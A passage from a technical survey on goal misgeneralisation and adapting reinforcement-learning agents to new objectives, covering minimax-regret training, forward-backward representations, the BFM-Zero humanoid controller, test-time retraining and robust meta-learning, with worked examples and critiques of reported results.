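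Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether describing agents as having goals helps predict their behaviour. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required such consistent preferences.

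This is good evidence that it is useful to describe those agents as having preferences. It does not show that they represent or plan towards a goal, since a simple attraction to certain shapes could produce the same scores. The evidence that the CoinRun agent has a goal is weaker, because its behaviour is so close to a habit.

An agent's preferences are hard to guess in advance. When Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always chose the star, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more.

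### Training on levels that expose the failure

If randomly placed coins in a few levels can correct the goal, training could find such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the true one.

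Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere may get a return of 0 in those levels, but its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce this agent. If every level is distinguishing at deployment, the agent's average return may be 0. This matches the coverage bound from the first section, since distinguishing levels are 100 times as common as in training and 100 × 0.01 = 1.

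Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the policy's highest regret in any level. In theory, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the policy trains on them. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels.

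Searching for high regret keeps the adversary from choosing levels that no policy can solve, because regret in those levels is zero. An adversary that searched for low returns might choose them, even though they reveal nothing about the policy's goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with domain randomisation, which here means sampling training levels from a fixed distribution. They used three grid worlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not always enough.

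The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One method also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the world where the cheese usually lies in a corner, all of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. The best combination used edits and calculated each level's highest possible return exactly. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

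That combination needs a program that can solve each level, which is rarely available outside simple games. Without one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the highest possible return from the best return the agent had achieved in the level. But if an agent could open three chests and has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is too low, and the adversary overlooks the level. In their version of Keys and Chests, the method with edits and estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation.

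Storing and repeating levels cannot create distinguishing levels if the original distribution contains none. In that case, the method worked only when its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, where designers may have thought about it least.

### Correcting or predicting the goal

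Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal using the new levels. Their agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. Their company's proprietary algorithm then compared images from these levels with images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the correct reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70%.

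The improvement over 59.13% is clear, but the method needs access to the new kind of level and further training on it. The person's choice also supplies information about the objective, though only one bit. Armstrong and colleagues do not report results for an agent trained with randomly placed coins from the start, so we can't tell how many of the remaining misses are capability failures.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes building an estimator into a planning agent that generates its own targets. The estimator rejects bad targets, partly by judging whether the agent can reach them. The paper argues that better estimates reduce both capability and goal failures. In CoinRun, however, the agent can easily reach the end of the level, so a reachability check would not reject that target.

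Brown and Young instead try to predict which goal an agent will learn. Their method represents the agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training on each object would change them. It predicts accurately even for types of training sequence it was not fitted to, but it does not itself stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Their experiments also show that later training may not fully correct a learned goal. Agents that learned to fetch one object and then trained on another still valued features of the first, even when the second did not share them.

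## A humanoid controller that receives its objective after training

Training fixed the CoinRun agent's goal, and correcting it took new levels and further training. Some controllers instead train without a task reward and receive their objective afterwards, as an input. Changing their objective only requires giving the same network a new input. They can still fail if the input cannot express what the user wants, or if they never learned the movements the new objective requires.

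### Rewards as weighted sums

Suppose that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe what the robot is doing. One feature, φ₁, might be 1 whenever the robot walks forward at the right speed and 0 otherwise. Another, φ₂, might be 1 whenever both its wrists are above its shoulders. With weights w₁ and w₂, the reward is

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

The weights stay the same throughout an episode, so the value of a policy is

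V = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the discounted totals of the two features that the policy collects on average. These totals are the policy's successor features. They depend on the policy, the starting state and the way the robot moves, but not on the weights.

Suppose that a walking policy has totals of (8, 1) and an arm-raising policy has totals of (2, 6). Their values under three sets of weights are:

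| Weights | Walking policy | Arm-raising policy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4 |

When the user changes the weights, the robot can recalculate both values and switch to the better policy without new learning. If the weights add up to 1, walking is better when its weight is above 5/11. The robot can learn the feature totals much as it learns ordinary values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) explains that these totals satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features replace the reward.

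However, the robot can only choose among policies it has already learned. A policy that walks with raised arms might have totals of (7, 6) and be worth 6.5 under equal weights, but neither of the two learned policies does this. Someone also has to choose the features before training. If the user later wants the robot to sit down, they can't express that objective with weights on walking and raised wrists.

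### Predicting which states will follow

Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that an agent meant to reach any place would need a feature for each one, and so infinitely many in a continuous space. They avoid choosing features by predicting which states a policy will visit.

Let M(π, s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. In the corridor from the first section, a robot that starts in cell 3 and always goes right enters cell 4 on its first step and cell 5 on its second. Its discounted visits to cells 1 to 5 are therefore (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9). To find the return, multiply each number by the reward for entering that cell and add up the results. A reward of 1 in cell 5 gives 0.9, and a reward of 1 in cell 1 gives 0. In general,

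Q(π, s, a) = Σₛ′ M(π, s, a, s′) · r(s′)

where Q is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards.

A forward-backward (FB) representation compresses these predictions for a whole family of policies. A list z of d numbers selects a policy π_z from the family. One network, F, turns a state, an action and z into d numbers that describe what will follow. Another network, B, turns a state into d numbers that describe how the agent can get there. Training adjusts F and B so that

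M(π_z, s, a, s′) ≈ ρ(s′) · F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common state s′ was in the training data, and FᵀB multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(π_z, s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, with z_r = Σₛ′ ρ(s′) · r(s′) · B(s′)

The controller receives the new objective only as the task vector z_r, which is the average of reward times B over the training states.

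In every state, the policy π_z picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. If z is the task vector z_r, this quantity is the policy's own Q-value under the new reward, so the policy is greedy with respect to its own Q-values, as the optimality equation requires. If the predictions are exact, the policy is optimal for the new reward from every starting state.

F has to predict what π_z will do, and π_z uses F to choose its actions, so the two have to improve together. Training requires no reward. It repeatedly picks a random z and some recorded transitions, then adjusts F and B so that the visits they predict from one state match the next state plus the discounted visits they predict from there.

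After training, a user who knows the reward function can compute the task vector by averaging r(s)·B(s) over stored training states. If the user can only observe rewards, the agent has to explore again to collect samples. For a single goal state g, the task vector is B(g), and the user can discourage a forbidden state by subtracting a multiple of its B vector. Touati and Ollivier give examples of simulated agents avoiding forbidden places and going to the nearer of two goals in this way, but report no success rates for them.

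### What a small representation leaves out

Touati and Ollivier give an example in which two numbers are enough for an agent to reach any goal. The agent moves around a ring of cells, such as the 12 hours on a clock face, and at each step it moves one hour either way or stays put. B(s) is the point on a unit circle at hour s, and F is the point at the hour to which the action leads. For an agent at 3 with a goal at 12, moving to 2 scores cos 60° = 0.5, staying scores 0 and moving to 4 scores −0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring action takes the agent the short way round, and the same rule works for all 12 goals. The scores rank the actions correctly, although they don't accurately count future visits.

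The same two numbers fail for some other rewards. If the user rewards both 12 and 6, their B vectors cancel and the task vector is zero, so every action gets the same score. If the user rewards both 12 and 3, the sum points halfway between 1 and 2. The agent then ends up at 1 or 2 instead of at either goal, and leaves 12 even if it started there.

An exact representation exists if there are finitely many states and actions and d is at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 36 for the clock. The policy is then optimal for any bounded reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that no smaller d can represent the visits exactly. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so its representation is always approximate.

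Touati and Ollivier show that if training makes F as accurate as B allows, the controller's policy is optimal for r_B, the weighted sum of B's components closest to the user's reward. The loss is then at most 2ε/(1−γ), by the bound from the first section with r_B as the old reward and the user's reward as the new one.

Errors in the predictions add to this loss. If the average error of FᵀB is at most ε from every state and action, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1−γ) for rewards between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.98, the value used for the humanoid below, the predicted visits should add up to 50. A policy can earn at most 50 from a reward between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/3, which is less than 1% of the predicted total. The theorem shows that better predictions guarantee better policies, but it is unlikely to give a useful guarantee for a real robot.

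Zheng and colleagues also prove that with a smaller d, the errors in predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. More training cannot remove these errors, which matters more than their size, since multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the error by ten. They also find no guarantee that the usual training will converge, because F and the policy keep changing each other. Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts the future under one fixed policy and produces a controller that improves on that policy by a single step. This method is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy, even in theory, but it did 24% better on average across ten simulated domains.

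### Training BFM-Zero

This kind of training is harder for a humanoid, because random behaviour mostly makes it fall over. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) argues that unsupervised exploration is therefore unlikely to produce useful experience, so it adds recordings of human movement to FB training. The resulting controller enables a simulated humanoid to maximise rewards, reach goal poses and track motions. Researchers call such controllers behavioural foundation models. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) traces their development from successor features through FB representations to humanoid robots.

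Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, apply the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which an earlier section described learning to stand up from the floor. They use recordings from LAFAN1, a set of 40 long motion-capture sequences totalling 2.4 hours that includes walking, dancing and getting up after a fall, and adapt the movements to the robot's body. The recordings contain poses and speeds but no motor commands, so the robot has to learn in simulation how to produce the movements. It practises for about 192 million steps, or 44 days of simulated time at 50 actions per second.

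The policy learns by reinforcement learning, although part of its training resembles imitation. It maximises the sum of three values:

- the FB value of the current task vector
- a value for moving like the people in the recordings, as judged by a network that learns to tell the two apart
- a value that penalises unsafe behaviour, such as jerky movements, slipping feet and joints near their limits

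The second and third values have small weights, but they keep the controller from purely maximising the user's reward. If the user wants an unnatural movement, the preference for human-like motion works against it.

In training, B receives the full simulated state of the body. The policy receives only its own recent actions and measurements the robot can make, which are the same kinds the getting-up policies received. The task vector has 256 entries.

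### Giving the robot an objective

A user can specify an objective for BFM-Zero in three ways:

| The user supplies | The task vector is |
|---|---|
| A reward function | The average of reward times B over 400,000 stored states |
| A target pose | B of that pose |
| A motion | The sum of B over the next few frames, recalculated as the motion proceeds |

One reward might be high when the wrists are more than a metre above the ground, and another when the robot moves backwards at 0.3 metres per second. Adding the two makes the robot walk backwards with raised arms. The technician in the earlier example, who wanted a fallen robot to stay down for a repair, could in principle supply a lying-down pose.

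The reward may also leave much of the motion unspecified. Li and colleagues computed several task vectors for the same arm-raising reward from different samples of stored states, and the robot raised its arms in different ways. They present this variety as useful, but a user who wants the arms raised in a particular way would have to specify that in the reward.

### Simulated and physical tests

Li and colleagues tested 24 rewards in simulation, including walking in different directions, turning, crouching and combinations of these with arm movements. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 per step, and an episode has 500 steps, so the return can't exceed 500. They measured tracking and pose errors as the square root of the sum of squared errors over 29 joints. An error of 1.1 corresponds to about 0.2 radians, or 12 degrees, per joint.

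| Version and test | Tracking error | Pose error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, fixed physics | 1.07 | 1.03 | 299 |
| Robot's sensors, varied physics | 1.10 | 1.14 | 222 |
| Same, in a second simulator | 1.08 | 1.10 | 207 |
| Same, with new motions and poses | 1.03 | 1.47 | not applicable |

The first row describes an idealised version that could not run on the real robot. The deployable controller tracked motions almost as well but earned about a quarter less on tasks specified by rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the rewards are sparse and so leave little room for error, and that the varied physics in the stored data may make the task vector less accurate. When they recalculated the vector from different samples, walking at 0.3 metres per second worked fairly consistently, but a few vectors for standing still did very badly. A user would therefore be wise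 to test each new vector in simulation before sending it to the robot.

The last row uses motions and poses from AMASS, a separate collection of recordings. The error on ten new poses was a third higher than on 21 poses from the training recordings. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets directly, because the new poses may be harder.

Li and colleagues measured the tracking error on the physical robot for six dances, walks and marches. The mean was 1.15, compared with 0.80 in simulation with varied physics. They describe the gap as only 0.0117 radians per joint, which is roughly the difference divided by 29, the number of joints. But the error is the square root of a sum of squares, so the difference should be divided by the square root of 29, which gives about 0.064 radians, or nearly 4 degrees. This is still modest for a dance, but over five times the published figure. Part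 of the gap may come from the real robot starting in a random pose.

Li and colleagues demonstrate control by rewards and goal poses on the physical robot but give no success rates. The robot walked, sat, crouched and raised its arms as the rewards specified, and moved smoothly from one target pose to the next. When a target pose was impossible, the robot settled into a natural pose close to it.

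### Searching for a better task vector

If a task vector works badly, BFM-Zero can search for a better one. It tries many vectors near the current one in a simulator, keeps the best, and samples new candidates around them. This test-time adaptation changes only the network's input, unlike the brief retraining in the next section.

Li and colleagues fixed a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and asked it to stand on one leg. The robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds with the original vector, but balanced for more than 15 seconds with the improved one. A similar search over a sequence of vectors reduced the tracking error by about 29% for a leap on a surface with different friction. Both results are single examples, and both involve changed dynamics more than a new objective.

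The search also helps to explain failures. In simulation, increasing the length of the task vector from 32 to 512 raised the average return from 214 to 307, but increasing it to 1,024 lowered the return to 252. After a search on selected tasks, the controller with 1,024 entries matched or beat the ones with 32 and 256. It could already perform the movements, but averaging over stored states had produced the wrong vector, so retraining the policy would not have been the right fix.

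### Objectives outside the representation

BFM-Zero cannot express every objective a user might have. B's input describes the body's height, pose and movement relative to the direction the robot is facing, but not objects or the robot's position in the room. A user can ask the robot to raise its hand but not to fetch the plate instead of the mug, because B's output doesn't depend on which one the robot is holding. The reward also depends on one state at a time, so "wave twice and then sit down" requires someone to switch task vectors at the right moment.

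*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds information about a box to the state, including its position, movement and contact with the robot's hands. One controller can then carry, push or kick the box, depending on its task vector. All three behaviours were in the training recordings, so the tests do not show whether the controller could learn a fourth from a reward alone.

In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add a depth camera so that the robot can cross uneven ground. They withhold the terrain from B so that the same reward gives the same task vector everywhere, and the policy adapts the movement to the ground. A user therefore cannot write a reward for standing on the top step. Wang and colleagues also found that a robot controlled only by a task vector may drift off course or step in place in front of an obstacle. They solved this by sending the desired heading and speed as separate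 inputs, because the task vector alone did not specify the objective precisely enough.

This method also depends on how well the stored data covers the task. The task vector is an average over stored states, so it is zero if the reward is zero in all of them. A reward for doing a handstand would give the controller no direction if the stored data contained no handstands. Li and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. Vectors computed from the human recordings worked better for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, which the recordings cover well, while vectors computed from the robot's own practice worked better for turning on the spot, crouching and walking low.

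However, the controller can do more than copy its recordings. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 random task vectors for ten seconds each and compared the resulting movements with the training clips. Most differed from their closest clip by much more than the controller's usual tracking error. Some of these movements may be useless, but they show that practice in simulation extended the controller's range. Li and colleagues still list its dependence on training motions as a limitation.

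### Who writes the new reward

Zero-shot control removes the need for retraining, but someone must still specify the objective. For a box-carrying task, Han and colleagues wrote separate rewards for grasping and lifting, moving towards the goal, lowering, releasing and placing the box. Another rule picks the task vector for each phase based on the distance to the box, contact with it and task progress. An engineer can do this faster than training a new policy, but a household user could not do it.

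A target pose or motion is easier to supply. Li and colleagues also had the robot follow movements taken from ordinary videos of people, despite gaps and errors in the reconstructed poses. But the controller will also follow details of a demonstration that the user may not care about. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) offers several modes of control through one interface, but acknowledges that it is still unclear whether this interface is the right one or how a higher-level policy should use it.

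Whatever the format, if nobody changes the task vector, the robot continues with the old objective, like the uninformed robot in the corridor.

### After pushes and from unusual starts

The controller can also face an initial-state shift while its objective stays the same. In theory, a task vector selects a policy that is good from every state, so a robot that falls over needs no new instruction. Li and colleagues gave BFM-Zero a standing pose with outstretched arms as its goal and kept the task vector fixed throughout. The robot stayed steady after a kick to the leg and took one step back after a hard push. When somebody dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to the pose.

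These demonstrations show that recovery is possible, but Li and colleagues do not report how often it succeeds or how hard the pushes were. The demonstrations also don't show recovery from entirely unfamiliar situations, because about 30% of training episodes began in randomly generated fallen positions and the simulation pushed the robot during training. Li and colleagues attribute the natural recoveries mostly to their learning method and the reward for human-like movement, and less to practice with disturbances. They do not report a comparison with a controller trained without falls and pushes, which would test this explanation.

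Li and colleagues also compared BFM-Zero with GMT, a controller trained to track motions. On the LAFAN1 motions, GMT's tracking error was 2.24 and BFM-Zero's was 1.08. GMT cannot stand up and struggles with movements on the ground, which raises its error, so the comparison doesn't show that BFM-Zero is twice as accurate at walking or dancing. They write that GMT typically fails to recover from pushes, falls and random starts, but give no recovery rates for either controller.

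Han and colleagues provide a clearer measurement for the box-carrying robot, which succeeded in 94.3% of normal attempts and 89.3% of attempts in which it fell. A controller that relied on a planner succeeded in 1.3% of attempts after falls. The small drop is good evidence that Han and colleagues' controller can resume a task whose reward it received after training. The rule for choosing the phase probably helps, because it can return the robot to an earlier phase when the robot loses contact with the box.

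Wang and colleagues count a robot as recovered if, within five seconds of a disturbance, its heading is within 30 degrees of the target and its horizontal speed error is at most 0.5 metres per second. They report that their controller recovers better than the controllers they compared it with. The criterion is lenient for slow movements, since a robot that should be walking at 0.4 metres per second would pass while standing still if it faced the right way.

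## Adapting to a new goal by brief retraining or trial episodes

BFM-Zero accepts a new objective without retraining, so one set of weights has to serve every objective a user might choose. Such a policy may do fairly well on many goals but poorly on the current one. If the user states the goal, the agent can use some computing time to practise for that goal alone; otherwise, it first needs trial episodes to find out what earns reward.

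### Practising on old recordings

In *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues (2026) study the case where the user states the goal. They train goal-conditioned policies offline, meaning from a fixed set of recordings, many of which show robots heading somewhere other than the stated goal. The reward is −1 per step until the robot is close enough to its goal, so the value of a state is minus the discounted number of steps remaining. Training covers a wide range of goals, but each test episode has only one.

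Their method, goal-conditioned test-time training (GC-TTT), retrains the policy for that goal while the episode is running. It uses no data beyond the recordings from the original training and the robot's current state. Every K steps, it does the following:

1. Restore the weights that the policy had after its original training.
2. Find all recorded stretches that begin within a distance ε of the robot's current state.
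3. Score each stretch by how well it serves the current goal g, and keep those above a set percentile.
4. Update the policy N times on these stretches, with the same loss function as in training but always with g as the goal.
5. Control the robot with the updated policy for the next K steps.

The score of a stretch that runs through states s₁ to s_H is

R(s₁, g) + γ R(s₂, g) + … + γᴴ⁻² R(s_H₋₁, g) + γᴴ⁻¹ V(s_H | g)

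where R is the reward for goal g and V is a value estimate from the critic. This is roughly the return the robot would get if it followed the recording to its end and then let the policy take over.

Suppose the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor and the user names cell 1 as the goal. One recording runs from cell 3 to cell 5, and another is a single step from cell 3 to cell 2. With γ = 0.9 and an accurate critic, the run to cell 5 scores −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 × 3.44 = −4.69, because the goal is then four steps away. The step to cell 2 scores higher, at −1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9, so GC-TTT trains on that step. Neither recording reaches cell 1, so only the critic's value for the last state shows which one leads toward it. Bagatella and colleagues also tried a version without a critic, but it works only if some recordings reach the goal.

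A new starting state changes which stretches are close enough, and a new goal changes their scores. One update therefore responds to both changes without anyone having to identify which occurred, although the user must still state the new goal. This follows from the selection rule, but the experiments did not measure it because they did not deliberately use starts or goals left out of training.

The distance measure limits what the method can do after an initial-state shift. In the ant maze, where a four-legged robot walks to a target, the measure compares only the position of the body's centre. For an ant lying on its back, the method would therefore select recordings of ants walking upright through the same spot, which would not help it get up. Bagatella and colleagues also tried measuring closeness with the critic, which could in principle take posture into account. The success rate was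 about the same (67 to 73%, compared with 73% using position), but they did not test unusual postures separately.

### Success in mazes and with a cube

The tests come from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning. A point, an ant or a humanoid has to cross a maze, or a robot arm has to move a cube. Each maze has one set of recordings with full demonstrations for every start and goal in the test, and another with only partial routes, which the policy has to join together.

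Bagatella and colleagues applied GC-TTT to policies from three training methods. GC-BC copies the recorded actions, so it is imitation rather than reinforcement learning. GC-IQL learns values from the recordings and favours the better actions. SAW also learns values, and trains the policy to act towards a distant goal as it would towards a nearer goal on the way. The table shows success rates without and with GC-TTT.

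| Test | GC-BC (imitation) | GC-IQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze, full demonstrations | 5% → 78% | 50% → 60% | 96% → 99% |
| Point maze, partial routes | 30% → 93% | 21% → 38% | 84% → 97% |
| Ant maze, full demonstrations | 29% → 48% | 64% → 85% | 97% → 97% |
| Ant maze, partial routes | 47% → 76% | 24% → 68% | 98% → 97% |
| Humanoid maze, full demonstrations | 7% → 21% | 32% → 56% | 85% → 92% |
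| Humanoid maze, partial routes | 33% → 68% | 10% → 49% | 78% → 84% |
| Cube | 5% → 8% | 74% → 75% | 73% → 71% |
| Average | 22% → 56% | 39% → 61% | 87% → 91% |

Bagatella and colleagues count 14 of the 21 differences as significant, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Eleven are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and only one of those is for SAW, the strongest method. None of the three differences on the cube task is significant, although Bagatella and colleagues write that this task confirms the trend. It is the only task in which a robot handles an object, so the results provide little evidence about fetching mugs and plates.

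GC-BC succeeded only 5% of the time in the point maze with full demonstrations, even though its recordings showed how to solve every test. After brief retraining on the same recordings, it succeeded 78% of the time. The original training, on all goals at once, had not produced a policy that used this information. Much of the gain in these mazes therefore comes from repairing that training rather than from adapting to a shift. The mazes with partial routes come closer to testing a shift, because no single recording has to connect the test start to the test goal, although together the recordings cover the ground between them.

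In the point and ant mazes with partial routes, retraining GC-IQL on random recordings did not help. Selecting recordings only for closeness or only for a high score helped slightly, and combining the two helped far more. Small errors in the scores did not reduce success in the ant maze. Success was 78% when Bagatella and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the scores' average size, compared with 73% without noise. With ten times as much noise, success fell to 31%.

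The retraining settings were tuned separately for each environment. Using one setting for all environments and training methods gave averages of 55%, 59% and 89%, so the gains do not depend much on this tuning.

### The cost of retraining during an episode

With settings that allowed extensive retraining, an episode of 1,000 steps took about 70 seconds, or about 14 actions per second. The original policy alone ran at about 190 actions per second. Retraining less often and without a critic raised the rate to more than 75. The added computation grows in proportion to the number of updates per round and the frequency of the rounds.

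The average does not show the pauses. Much of the computation happens at the start of the episode, and the rest comes in bursts every K steps. A real humanoid in mid-stride cannot wait for a burst to finish as a simulator can, and the humanoid policies in the earlier sections act 50 times per second. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that fast control would require spreading out the delays or retraining less often.

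Frequent retraining raised the success rate in the difficult ant maze, where the critic's estimates became unreliable more than about 200 steps ahead. In the simpler point maze, retraining more than once every 200 steps brought no further benefit. Making too many updates in one round could lower performance, because the policy trains for too long on a small selection of recordings. Bagatella and colleagues gave the same amount of computation to larger policy networks without retraining, but these did not perform significantly better than the original network.

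The same computing time can instead be spent on a graph search, which Opryshko and colleagues proposed in 2025. The search leaves the policy's weights unchanged and uses the recordings to find a chain of intermediate goals. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that it does at least as well as GC-TTT in mazes, but point out that the computation needed to build the graph grows with the square of the number of recorded states. GC-TTT can also improve how the policy moves, which choosing better intermediate goals cannot do.

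*Dejavu* (2025) uses a lighter version for vision-language-action models as a baseline. The large network stays fixed, and a single update before the episode changes only a small added policy that corrects its actions. This version ranks recordings by how similar both their states and their goals are to the current ones. Because it updates only once, it cannot select new recordings if the robot goes off course during the episode.

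### Learning to find out what a task rewards

GC-TTT needs the goal from the start because it uses the goal to score the stretches. Meta-reinforcement learning is used when the agent has to infer the goal. It trains the agent on many tasks so that the agent learns how to explore a new one and use what it finds. The result is a meta-policy, which chooses each action based on all the states, actions and rewards so far in the current task, including those from earlier episodes. The meta-policy is often a recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

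Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret of a meta-policy π on a task T as

Regret(π, T) = best possible return in T − average return over the first k episodes

Ordinary meta-training minimises the average regret over tasks from a training distribution p. In the corridor, a robot that searched the wrong end first earned 0.59 instead of 0.9. If the reward stays in the same place for a second episode, a robot with a memory walks straight to it and earns 0.9. Its average return over the two episodes is 0.745, so its average regret is 0.155, half the regret from one episode. The initial search reduces the average return less when the objective stays the same for more episodes.

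How the agent explores depends on the tasks it trained on. If the reward was always in cell 4 or 5, the agent never needed to search to the left. When the reward moves to cell 1, the agent may keep going right and never find a reward to learn from. Ajay and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to find hidden targets. It explores well when the targets lie in the training area but fails when they lie slightly outside it.

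### A family of robust meta-policies

Ajay and colleagues prepare for such failures by letting an adversary change the task distribution during training. The meta-policy solves

min_π max_q E_{T∼q}[Regret(π, T)], subject to D(p‖q) ≤ ε

This is minimax-regret training, as in the grid worlds with the mouse, except that the adversary chooses a task distribution q instead of single levels. q can differ from the training distribution p by at most ε, as measured by the KL divergence D, which is the average over p of log(p/q).

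For instance, if the adversary moves a tenth of each training task's probability to new tasks, the divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The divergence is the same however much the new tasks differ from the old ones, so someone also has to decide which new tasks the adversary can choose from.

A larger ε prepares the agent for more tasks but slows its search in familiar ones. Ajay and colleagues analyse this trade-off in a simplified problem, where the agent explores until it finds the goal and then returns to it in every later episode. Regret here is the expected number of episodes to find the goal, and the share of probability that moves to other tasks replaces the KL divergence.

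For example, the robot might search a building with ten rooms downstairs and ten upstairs, checking one room chosen at random in each episode. All training goals were downstairs. The table shows how many episodes the search takes on average.

| Share of searches upstairs | All goals downstairs | 10% of goals upstairs | 50% of goals upstairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |
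| A quarter | 13.3 | 16 | 26.7 |
| Half | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each column has a different best value of ε, so no single value is best for every shift. Ajay and colleagues therefore train a family of meta-policies with increasing values of ε, starting with ε = 0, which is ordinary meta-training. They call the method DiAMetR.

If the new tasks occur in training but are rare, the adversary only has to make them more common. For tasks that never occur in training, DiAMetR learns a generator that turns a code, which is a short list of numbers, into a reward function. The codes of the training tasks roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and the adversary chooses another distribution whose KL divergence from it is at most ε. Training alternates between improving the meta-policy on the generated tasks, shifting the codes towards tasks the meta-policy handles badly, and adjusting a penalty that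 enforces the KL limit.

After deployment, the agent does not know how far the tasks have shifted, so it treats the choice of meta-policy as a gambler treats a row of slot machines. It tries one meta-policy on a new task for k episodes, records the return and chooses again. Thompson sampling, the rule it uses, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. (Ajay and colleagues describe picking options in proportion to their average reward. That would be a different rule, which would not settle on the best one.)

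### Hidden targets farther out

Ajay and colleagues tested DiAMetR on four main simulated tasks. In the first three, an ant has to find a hidden target, a robot arm has to touch a hidden object, and another arm has to push a block to a hidden place. In the fourth, the target is fixed and the wind varies, which is a dynamics shift. The ant task's moving target counts as an objective shift under the film test from the first section.

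In one version of the ant task, the training targets lay up to 0.5 units from the centre. The test targets lay in rings farther and farther out, up to 0.7 units, which nearly doubles the area to search. In another version, training included distant targets, but they were rare. Slightly under 1% of training targets lay in the ring from 0.65 to 0.7.

DiAMetR matched or outperformed three other meta-learning methods, RL², VariBAD and HyperX, on the training distribution and after the shifts. Its advantage grew as the shift got larger, though its own performance fell. To make the comparison fair, Ajay and colleagues gave the other methods as much practice on the new distribution as DiAMetR used to choose its meta-policy. Choosing the meta-policy during deployment also worked better than fixing a medium ε in advance. The meta-policy with a very large ε did worse when the shift was small, as in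 the building example.

These results support the idea of a family, but the shifts were mild and the generator had a useful assumption built in. For tasks with a reward of 0 or 1, the generator averages the positions where the agent received a reward and produces a reward function that is high around a single place, so a new task is just a new place. When Ajay and colleagues removed this structure, performance on the shifted tasks fell.

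### The price of inferring a goal

DiAMetR used 250 trials to choose a meta-policy. In the ant task, each trial consists of two episodes of 200 steps, so selection takes 100,000 steps. The agent can solve a new task in two episodes only after this selection. The trials are worthwhile if many more tasks from the same distribution follow, as they might in a warehouse that has moved its shelves outwards. They make little sense for a household robot whose owner wants it to do a single task it wasn't trained for. An ordinary meta-policy doesn't need this selection phase, but it still has to explore in each new task.

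The agent also needs a reward after deployment. In the ant simulation, the program has the target's position and gives a reward of 1 when the ant gets close enough. An engineer who could build a detector for this on a real robot would usually know the goal too, and could give it to the robot directly. Inferring the goal from reward makes more sense when people can recognise success but can't specify it in advance, for instance by pressing a button when they like the result. They would then have to judge every trial, including the many failures.

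An unfamiliar kind of objective is harder still. DiAMetR's generator can place a target farther away, but a reward that marks a single place cannot express "visit the kitchen and then the hall" or "stay away from the cat". Increasing ε gives the adversary more freedom among the generator's tasks but adds no new kinds of task. GC-TTT has a similar limit because its goals are states to reach. It can also fail to help when the recordings contain little relevant to the current state and goal, which Bagatella and colleagues consider likely in complex scenes with many objects.

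### Offline training that leaves room to adapt

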